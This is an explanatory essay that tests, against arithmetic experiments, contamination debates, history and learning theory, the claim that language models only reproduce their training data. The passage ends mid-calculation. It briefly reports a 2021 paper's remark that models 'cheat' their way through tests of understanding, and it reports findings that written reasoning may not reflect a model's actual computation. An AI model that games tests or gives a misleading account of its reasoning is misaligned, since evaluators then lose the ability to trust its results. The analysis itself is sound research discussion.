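# Testing the claim that AI models can only reproduce their training data

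## What the claim says and what would count against it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, and many critics have argued that the models can only give that text back, whole or in pieces. "Stochastic parrot" is the best-known label for this idea. The answer affects how much these systems can add to science and whether they could pose dangers beyond those already in print. But critics mean different things by the claim, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

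### How a language model is made and used

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Numbers are split into tokens too. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cuts a run of digits into groups of three, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters.

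The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across all the training text. The finished model consists of parameters and keeps no archive of the text, though the parameters may encode parts of it. Memorization means storing particular training examples in a form that lets the model reproduce them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text.

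Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts it toward those that score well. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to match them all.

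Reinforcement learning complicates the phrase "training data", because the model learns from text it produced itself, which may be scored on little more than whether the final answer was right. Türkoğlu gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that had no fine-tuning on worked answers before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. The rise alone does not show whether the training created a skill or drew out one the model already had from pretraining.

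To use the model, a person gives it a prompt, which is a question, perhaps with instructions, examples or documents. The model's parameters stay fixed while it responds. It computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The prompt matters to the dispute because a model could copy from it as well as from the training data, and a hint in the prompt can supply much of the answer.

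### Four claims, and a fifth that excludes nothing

The crudest version is the copying claim, that a model's outputs are exact or near-exact passages from its training text. One long output with no near match in that text would refute it, provided someone can search the text. A program that typed random letters would also produce such an output, which is why the other versions concern correct answers and not merely new strings. Refuting the copying claim would not mean that models never copy, since they sometimes reproduce long passages of well-known works.

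The shallow recombination claim holds that a model splices stored fragments or templates and learns no general procedure. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives an early and careful statement of a similar view, that a well-prompted model that seems to reason correctly is mimicking sound arguments in its training set or in the prompt. The paper says that to justify full trust in a model's arguments, someone would have to examine the network's internals and find a mechanism that really follows the rules of inference. Such a discovery would refute the claim for the task studied. Correct answers across a range of cases too wide for any stock of fragments would also refute it, though less directly, especially if the remaining errors looked like slips in carrying out a method.

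According to the coverage claim, models may learn real procedures, but they succeed only on problems close to ones in their training data. To refute this, a model would have to succeed reliably out of distribution, on problems that differ in kind from the training examples and are not merely absent from them. For example, multiplying a pair of numbers that isn't in the training data is not a different kind of problem. The critic has to define "close" before the test, because no evidence could count against the claim if a problem were called close whenever a model solved it.

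The last claim, the no-new-ideas claim, is that a model may solve new problems, but only with ideas people have already written down. A solution that depended on an unprecedented idea would refute it. Solving an open problem is not enough by itself, since a combination of known methods may have been enough to solve it. This is the hardest of the four claims to refute, partly because nobody can survey everything ever written and partly because specialists will disagree about whether an idea is new or a variation on an old one.

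The four claims are ordered by how much ability they attribute to the models, from least to most. Evidence against the no-new-ideas claim therefore also counts against the other three, while evidence against the copying claim doesn't count against the rest. In much of the public argument, people switch between these claims without saying so.

People also make a fifth claim, that everything a model produces is a remix because it consists of old words or old ideas. No output could count against this claim until the critic says how large the pieces are. The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* illustrates this with a model that takes one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain. Most people would agree to call the result regurgitation, but if the model took one word from each, that would just be how language works. Even a newly coined word wouldn't count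 against the claim, since the model builds it from existing tokens. Human work would also be remixing by this standard. A mathematician's proof uses inherited definitions and rules of inference, and the post's author, who designs origami, remarks that the charge fits origami even more plainly. The remix claim becomes the copying claim if the pieces are passages, and shallow recombination if they are fragments and templates. If they are single words, it is true of every speaker and doesn't distinguish models from people.

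### A counting example

Simple arithmetic can rule out the explanation that a model multiplies correctly because it saw the answers in training, even without access to its training data. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs. A large training set holds roughly 10^13 to 10^14 tokens. Even if a set of 10^14 tokens contained only products of eight-digit numbers, with no repeats and one token per product, it would cover 1.2% of the pairs, or 2.5% if the model also treated a × b and b × a as the same problem. With three-digit tokens, a written product takes about 14 tokens, which lowers the share to below 0.2%, and real training text contains hardly any such products.

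Storage sets a second limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The product of two eight-digit numbers takes up to 53 bits, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that stored nothing else could hold a table of about 1.1 × 10^11 products, or one for every 75,000 pairs. The models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the table would cover under 2% of the pairs. If a model used regularities in multiplication to shrink the table, it would be using a procedure, not just recalling stored products.

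An earlier philosophical version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. His paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* imagines a person who cannot add but must use a book to find the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. The book could be Book A, which lists the answer to every such problem and would need 10^200 entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Or it could be Book B, a pamphlet-sized book containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through columns and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add.

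The argument applies only if models can multiply well enough. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) asked several models to multiply 500 pairs of randomly generated numbers with up to 15 significant digits, some pairs much easier than others. GPT-5 got 97.8% exactly right when it could reason at length, using an average of 8,749 tokens per problem, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning, using about 21 tokens. The researchers forbade calculators but could not rule out hidden tools inside the companies' systems. This is less of a concern for GPT OSS 120B, which scored 87.2%, because anyone can download and run it.

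The gap between long and short reasoning helps distinguish calculation from recall. Looking up an answer takes no working, whereas long multiplication produces intermediate results that a model has to store. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models trained on four-digit products in the standard way scored under 1% because they had no way to keep earlier results while producing later digits.

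Models' errors support the same conclusion. For *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most mistakes were of two kinds: the model had misaligned the two numbers, or had mishandled a carry where a column summed to exactly 9 or 10. These accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. If the models were looking up sums in an incomplete table of memorized answers, there would be no reason to expect mistakes at the carries. The carrying errors also looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 36% for a 2% failure rate and 50 such carries.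 A sound method with a small chance of error at each step will therefore fail on most problems that are long enough.

"Reliable" therefore needs a limit on the number of digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, while smaller ones collapsed at four digits and all failed at fifteen. Still, 50% on random pairs would be twenty times what the most generous lookup table could achieve. The pairs must be random, though. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026), three newer models got every product right up to nine digits, but the hardest item was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a pair so tidy that its product may well be on the web.

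The counting rules out a store of answers but not a stored procedure. A model may have learned long multiplication from the many schoolbooks that describe it, so the counting is not evidence against the coverage claim or the no-new-ideas claim. The shallow recombination claim is harder to defend, at least for arithmetic. A defender could say that the times table and the carrying rule are fragments too, but Book B and a child's arithmetic also rely on a memorized table. Levesque's criterion for real addition is that the method extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers. By that standard, the failures at fifteen digits count somewhat against the models, though accumulated slips could explain them as well as a missing method could.

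### Contamination and closed data

For most tasks nobody can count the possible questions, so it is harder to rule out that a model has stored the answers. Contamination is the presence of a test problem, or a close variant of it, in the training data. It happens easily because researchers publish a test, people discuss the answers online, and later data collection picks up both. A correct answer is then as consistent with memorization as with reasoning. This doubt goes back at least to GPT-3 in 2020. Türkoğlu recounts that GPT-3's developers left open whether examples in the prompt taught the model an unfamiliar task or helped it recognize one from training.

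In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) generalized this doubt. He argues that current reports of machine reasoning fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be open to refutation. Companies keep much of their training data private, and outsiders have no tool for searching it. Even with access, they could miss a supposed discovery that might already be there in another formulation or language. Companies also keep updating their models, so a later attempt to repeat an experiment may run on a different system. Without a record of the conversation, readers cannot tell how much the scientist supplied through the prompts. Unreported failures also make the successes look more typical than they are.

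Mossel asks for disclosure of the training algorithm, the training data with an effective search tool, the resulting model, and the full transcript of the interaction with it. With all four, others could in principle repeat the work and look for its sources.

The demand is reasonable, but if closed data protect the statement "the model worked this out" from refutation, they equally protect the statement "it must have been in the training data somewhere". The first statement is easier to refute, because a single earlier publication of the result would disprove it, and anyone with access to a library can look for one.

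Researchers can also choose problems whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data. One way is to keep the problems secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The organisation has published only two of them and tests models on the other 48. Another way is to use problems posed after training ended, which requires a model with a known, fixed training date. A third is to use unsolved problems, and Bie and colleagues note that mathematicians already use these systems on such problems. The training data cannot contain a solution to an unsolved problem unless it includes an obscure or unpublished one that everyone had missed.

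These methods only partly avoid Mossel's difficulty. They test most directly whether a model copied its answer. A new problem may still closely resemble old ones, and an open problem may be solvable by a known method that no one had thought to apply, so testing the coverage and no-new-ideas claims requires a further comparison with the literature. Dividing credit between person and machine still requires the transcript. Even a complete transcript is limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kreitner and colleagues' results show that long written working can greatly affect whether the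 answer is right, but they do not show that the working accurately records the computation inside the network.

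## Where the claim came from and how it has changed

The claim is older than language models, and for most of its history people made it about other machines. Some meant that a machine cannot have an original idea, others that it cannot handle a sentence it has never seen, and others that it does not know what its words mean. People now use "stochastic parrot" for all three claims, so it is hard to tell whether a critic turned out to be wrong, changed position, or never held the view in question.

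### From the Analytical Engine to learning machines

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She added that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

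This is the no-new-ideas claim, applied to a machine that carries out instructions people have written. Lovelace's position is incompatible with the copying claim, because she thought the engine could produce results nobody yet knew. In another note she explained that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, provided someone knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the Moon's motion, for which astronomers had published about 295 coefficients, but their calculations agreed exactly on only 101. She also expected that rewriting mathematics in a form the engine could use would lead people to see it in new ways.

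The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that she had no reason to think the machines she knew of were capable of originality, but thought other machines might be. He answered the objection that a machine can never do anything "really new" by saying that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught, or from following well-known general principles. He preferred the version that a machine can never take people by surprise, because it was easier to test. He reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated their behaviour in a hurry. He expected critics to reply that such surprises came from a creative act on his part, not the machine's.

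His better argument is that people see no merit in merely working out the consequences of a fact because they tend to assume that a mind grasps them all as soon as it grasps the fact. But a proof of an old conjecture only draws a consequence from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so hardly any theorem would count as new if consequences did not.

Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, a method that resembles reinforcement learning. Learning of this kind weakens the reason Lovelace gave, because the developers of a language model write its training program but not the procedures it learns, and they often do not know what those procedures are. Her conclusion could still hold for a machine that learns, but it would need a different argument.

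### Sentences that nobody has said before

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky gave two strings of words that he assumed had never occurred in English: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Any English speaker can tell that the first is grammatical and the second is not. Chomsky concluded that a statistical model of grammar would have to reject both for the same reason, that neither had occurred before. He thought a model based on statistics of word sequences had no basis for judging sequences it had not counted, which is close to the coverage claim.

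That is true of a plain table of counts. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira showed that it is not true of statistical models in general. He used a small model, trained on newspaper text, that sorted words into hidden classes of its own. It estimated the probability that word *w₂* follows word *w₁* by summing over the classes *c*:

P(*w₂* | *w₁*) = Σ P(*w₂* | *c*) × P(*c* | *w₁*)

A language model can assign a sensible probability to two words that never occur together in its training text if similar words often do. Pereira's model assigned the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one, although no one had given it any rules of grammar. Modern language models are far more complex, but they too can assign sensible probabilities to sequences that are not in their training text.

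The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different objection to neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They noted that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know only one of the sentences, but a speaker of the language understands both. A system that builds sentences from parts according to rules is automatically systematic. A neural network, they argued, could just as easily have one ability without the other, so its design doesn't explain why the two go together.

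Fodor and Pylyshyn did not firmly predict that networks would fail, although their argument resembles an early shallow recombination claim. They allowed that someone might build a rule-using system out of a neural network, in which case the rules would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the means of implementing them. Researchers have since tested for systematicity by training networks on some combinations of parts and withholding others. A network that passed would refute the popular belief that networks only store phrases, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the result because their claim was about what explains the ability.

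### The octopus, the parrot and meaning

The modern argument began with *Climbing towards NLU*, in which the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) claimed that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings.

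They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages without seeing what the words refer to. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen plenty of it. But when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for help building one, or asks how to make a weapon from sticks to fend off a bear, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

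The octopus in the story does not know what a coconut is, and it also fails at new tasks, so the story combines an argument about meaning with a prediction about performance. In an appendix to the paper, Bender and Koller made the prediction concrete by giving GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was trained only to predict the next token, but it solved almost every two-digit addition problem when the prompt included some worked examples.

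The prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. The argument about meaning may still hold, since a correct "eight" doesn't show that the model intends to communicate anything. But if a system without meaning can answer correctly, nobody can predict from its lack of meaning which problems it will fail on.

The parrot comparison came the following year, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". The remark about stitching concerns how a model works and amounts to the shallow recombination claim. The remark about meaning repeats the 2020 argument and rests mainly on its premise that training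 text contains only form. The paper also cited experiments in which models lost their apparent understanding once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Those experiments tested models of that time, such as BERT from 2018, and could not show what later ones would learn.

The paper also does not claim that models can only copy their training data. It treats memorization separately, as a privacy risk, because someone with the right prompts might extract personal information from a model. It says larger models are more vulnerable to this. Most of its predictions concern social harm. It warns that models will repeat and amplify prejudices, that extremists could use them to fill message boards, and that readers will trust fluent text that nobody is accountable for. It does not name a task that models will never be able to do, although it says they can "cheat" their way through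 tests of understanding.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, examined the definition sentence by sentence and narrowed it to systems that produce fluent text without informed intention and operate without accountability. The 2021 paper had said that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio acknowledged the obvious objection that much of the web consists of people doing just that, but replied that the data preserve the form of such exchanges and not the intent. He had most trouble with the statement that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now fine-tune their systems on people's judgments of which answers are better. This makes it difficult to apply the definition unchanged to current chatbots, since their training is no longer limited to predicting text that other people wrote.

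The label soon came to stand for a lack of novelty, which is how most people now understand it, although the 2021 paper had not set out to prove that models lack novelty. *Machine Learning* (2022), a textbook by Lindholm, Wahlström and colleagues, explained the label as the idea that models are limited by their training data and merely repeat its contents with some randomness. After ChatGPT's release that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too, and so was everyone else. This meaning was common by the time the American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

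Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the original emphasis. She quotes Lovelace's passage as an early warning against hype, and writes that today's chatbots are more complex than the rule-based ELIZA program of 1966 but "are also only manipulating linguistic form". She suggests that people who report that a model reasons may be misreading a system that repeatedly outputs likely next words, because making sense of language involves imagining a mind behind it. She also explains that machine-learning systems extract patterns from training data and apply them to inputs outside it, and that researchers routinely test this on data they have held back. So she does not think that models can only reproduce their training data.

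Her position on meaning has hardly changed since 2020, and it would be unfair to accuse her of changing her standard. The problem is that she still draws some conclusions about performance from it. One example is translating "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, where the translator has to know who "they" are to choose the right pronoun. She writes that surface patterns can approximate this, but that in general it requires understanding. By 2022 language models were scoring above 90% on a standard set of such sentences. Either surface patterns go much further than her argument suggested or the models have some of the knowledge she says they lack, and her argument gives no way to tell which.

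### Compression, interpolation and retrieval

Other critics said more about what models could and could not do. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared a language model to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Software that displays the file fills the gaps by averaging nearby points. He thought ChatGPT does something similar with text, and that it looks like a student who has understood the material because it paraphrases instead of quoting. Chiang was making a shallow recombination claim and explaining why the output seldom matches any source exactly.

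Chiang saw one way the comparison could fail. The best way to compress many sums is to learn arithmetic, since a program that knows the rules can discard the examples. He argued that GPT-3 had not learned arithmetic, because its accuracy fell to about 10% on five-digit numbers. This was a reasonable test, and newer models do much better on it, as GPT-5's multiplication results show. Chiang also suggested that a company's willingness to train new models on its old models' output would be a sign of quality, since copying a photocopy doesn't improve it. Developers now do this routinely, both in reinforcement learning and when they train one model to match others, as DeepSeek did. However, they select or score the text first, which has no equivalent in photocopying.

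The psychologist Gary Marcus has made the coverage claim since the 1990s. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a small network that is trained to copy binary numbers but is shown only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. A person who had seen the same examples would normally guess that the rule is to repeat the number. The network fails because the part that produces the last digit was never trained to produce a 1. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind generalize only within the range of their training examples, and that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules.

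In May 2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The deadline is three years away, but this prediction already looks doubtful. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that a start-up, Math, Inc., had used such a translator to help check work that won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, more quickly.

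Marcus argued in July 2025 that the success of models equipped with programming tools vindicated his case for combining networks with symbols. He had recommended such hybrids for decades, so he didn't invent this position to avoid defeat. But it narrows what the coverage claim can rule out, because if the claim applies only to networks working alone, the performance of a system that can run programs no longer tests it. A program that checks proofs gives only limited help, though, since it can reject a bad step but doesn't supply a good one.

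François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, turned his version of the claim into a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined by how efficiently a system acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and experience. Because enough training data can produce skill at almost any task, he published ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. He later described language models as stores of small programs learned from data. In his account, a prompt retrieves one of these programs, and the model can blend neighbouring programs but cannot assemble a new one for an unfamiliar problem. This is a clear statement of the coverage claim, and it is more generous than the parrot comparison because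 he grants that models learn procedures.

The results supported Chollet's view for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do. He attributed o3's success to a search through possible chains of thought, which would let it put together a solution it had not stored. He added that o3 was not yet generally intelligent and that a harder version of the test was coming.

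Chollet conceded the point that the old test was meant to decide, although introducing a new test after the old one was beaten can look like moving the goalposts. He gave up a claim about every language model but still held that the newer ones fell short of human flexibility. He also said the series of tests would end when people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

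The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati called what language models do "approximate retrieval". In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that they reconstruct likely text rather than look up exact records, so they can produce new sentences and still fail to plan. His group's main evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. Models that could solve some of these puzzles failed almost completely when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words. In September 2024, the group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The group treated o1 as a new kind of system but did not call its planning reliable.

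Since then Kambhampati has mostly argued about a different question, whether a model's chain of thought is the reasoning it appears to be. The laboratory's experiment with altered steps is part of that argument. A model could write a misleading account of its work and still have found an answer that nobody had stored for it. He has also suggested that reinforcement learning on checked answers gradually builds the checker's judgments into what the model can retrieve. This may be partly right, but if "retrieval" includes methods that a model developed by trying solutions and learning which ones worked, the term no longer separates retrieving from learning to solve problems.

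### Moved goalposts and narrower claims

By January 2026 mathematicians were largely arguing about whether AI could produce new ideas. That month two people used GPT-5 to solve an open problem from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the solution used well-known methods. According to The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, he compared the system to a clever student who has memorized everything for the test without understanding it deeply. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, was more impressed, but he had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas that humans could not, and said he would be surprised if it did so soon.

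Bloom's standard requires ideas that people could never have, which is a higher bar than the no-new-ideas claim sets by asking for ideas that people have not written down. The difference mattered in April, when ChatGPT solved another Erdős problem with a strategy that surprised specialists, who had been rewriting the question in the language of probability. People had apparently overlooked ChatGPT's approach, but nothing suggests that they could not have found it.

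Castelvecchi quoted the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that only a year earlier, people had thought there might be some fundamental obstruction, "that LLMs could never go beyond their training data". Bubeck, whose employer sells these models, did not say who had thought this, but Chollet and Marcus had both argued for such an obstruction in print. The same article reported that the systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. The two statements are compatible, because a model can use a method from its training data to solve a problem that isn't in it.

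The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accused sceptics in September of playing a shell game in which they name a feat that would change their minds, then deny ever doubting it when AI achieves it and name another. He admitted that he too had misjudged how important AI would become. The charge fits much of the public argument, where people who once said models only repeat text now say models only recombine known ideas, and describe this as the same view. It fits the published critics less well. Bender and Koller made a prediction that failed, and Chollet said openly that a result had changed his assessment.

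Some critics deny that performance should settle the matter. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) object both to colleagues who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss the models and to those who revise their criticism as the models improve. They ask in what sense the models work and who is harmed, including people whose labour the systems displace. Better scores would not answer the question of harm. But Ray and Guest also describe statistical pattern-matching as taking the place of thinking, and that claim does depend on what the models are doing.

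On 20 November 2026 Aaronson published a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's models, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, had proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The title was ironic, but many readers took it literally and scolded Aaronson for belittling the models, so he added a note explaining the joke. The joke depends on the popular sense of "stochastic parrot", in which a parrot can only repeat what it has heard. The 2021 paper's remark about meaning is compatible with such a proof, because a system might conceivably produce one without intending to communicate anything. Its remark about "haphazardly stitching" is much harder to reconcile with a very long proof in which a computer has checked every step.

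## What learning theory implies

Several theorems in learning theory allow more novelty than they first appear to. They seem to support the recombination view, which people sometimes present as a mathematical necessity on the grounds that training fits a network to its examples, so the network can only return some mixture of them. The theorems are sound, but a mixture of examples can contain a general rule.

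### A weighted sum of training examples

The small adjustments to a network's parameters during training follow a method called gradient descent. The training program calculates how much a change in each parameter would raise or lower the error on the training examples, and this list of sensitivities, the gradient, sets the direction of the next adjustment. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved that if the steps are very small, the trained network's answer to a new input *x* is

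y(*x*) = Σ aᵢ K(*x*, *xᵢ*) + b

The sum runs over the training examples *xᵢ*, and b is the answer the network gave before training. K measures how similar the new input is to each example, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on that example affected the network during training. A kernel machine is a program that answers by comparing new inputs with examples in this way. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect store their examples and match new inputs against them, and he doubted the common view that they discover new ways to represent data.

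The proof is short. Each training step is a sum of small pushes, one from each example. A push changes the answer to *x* only if that answer is sensitive to the same parameters as the answer to *xᵢ*. The similarity K therefore multiplies the two sets of sensitivities together and adds up the results over the whole of training:

K(*x*, *xᵢ*) = ∫ ∇y(*x*) · ∇y(*xᵢ*) dt

A model whose output is a weighted sum over its training examples can still apply a rule correctly far outside their range. Suppose the model is y = wx, with w starting at 0, and the training examples are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6. Training brings w to 2. For the input 1,000, the three examples contribute 1000/7, 4000/7 and 9000/7, which add up to 2,000. The model has correctly doubled an input over 300 times larger than any it was trained on.

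The toy model could only learn a straight line through zero, so much of the rule was there from the start. In a deep network, the sensitivities change as the network learns, and so does the measure of similarity. Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be very far apart and still count as similar by this measure. In the same way, two additions with no digits in common could be similar because both depend on parameters that carry the one. The weights can thus encode learned features even though the formula is written only in terms of examples.

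Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended the theorem to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. They noted that the finished network is not quite a standard kernel machine, although its rate of change at each moment is. In their experiments, networks solved some simple tasks perfectly. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from the training examples. The researchers took this as support for Domingos's view, but the formula holds for the successes too. It would also hold for a network that had learned flawless long multiplication, so it doesn't show whether a network has learned a procedure.

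### Mosaics of image patches

A stronger result for the recombination view concerns diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the observation that a model that learned this task perfectly from a finite set of images could only reproduce those images. As its noisy picture came closer to one of them, the model would pull it more strongly towards that image until the two matched. Original images must therefore come from a failure to learn the task perfectly.

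They traced this failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Such a network adjusts each pixel based only on the pixels around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere. The best it can do under these limits is to pull each small patch towards a patch from any position in any training image. If the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image, a perfect learner could produce only those two, while a network limited to three-by-three neighbourhoods could produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns.

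Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula that needs no training, apart from setting the patch size to match the network. Given the same starting noise, it predicted the individual images that small trained networks would produce. For the best-predicted network on each of four image collections, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which occur because each part of the picture is generated without information from distant parts. The shallow recombination claim describes these networks almost exactly.

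Kamb and Ganguli's theory does not carry over to language models, which rely on attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the input influence one another. When they tried their formula on an image model with attention, the median score fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that assumed pure memorization. The model often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, and the theory doesn't explain how.

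How much a model copies also depends on the amount of training data. In a doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained image diffusion models on sets of increasing size. The models mostly returned copies when trained on few images and mostly produced new images when trained on many. Near the transition, some outputs were "spurious", meaning that they matched no training image but the model repeatedly produced near-duplicates of them. Larger networks needed more data before they stopped copying. Pham also found memorization and generalization occurring together in text diffusion models.

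Kamb and Ganguli's puzzle has a counterpart in ordinary language models. If a passage occurred only once in the training text, a model that fitted the text perfectly would give all the probability to the token that followed it. If a passage never occurred, what the model writes next depends on the network's design and on how training went, because the training objective does not determine it. The result could be a splice or a procedure.

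### Inside or outside the data

Critics often say that networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between known examples. Interpolation is easy to define on a line, where 5 lies between 3 and 8. For data described by many numbers, "between" usually means inside the convex hull, the region that contains every weighted average of the examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that networks hardly ever interpolate by this definition. If points are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so the threshold is near 10^115 examples.

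Real images are not spread evenly, so the researchers also tested three standard collections. A trained network represented each image internally as 512 numbers, and the researchers kept only 30 of them. Even then, only 14% of test images in one collection were inside the hull, and 1% or less in the other two.

This refutes the statement that networks succeed because new inputs lie inside the hull. It barely weakens the coverage claim, because an input can be outside the hull and still be close to a training example. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reported that every test image in one collection lay outside the hull, but not very far, at about 27% of the hull's diameter. Conversely, the average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a lorry is inside the hull by definition, though it resembles neither. Balestriero and colleagues concluded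 that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalize. For Chollet's idea of blending neighbouring programs, a better guide would have to measure distance between programs, which is much harder to define than distance between images.

### Counting combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued directly against the parrot view. They assumed that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, such as following a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to, and that texts mix these skills at random. The number of possible combinations soon outgrows any training set. With 1,000 skills, the number of sets of five is

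(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10^12

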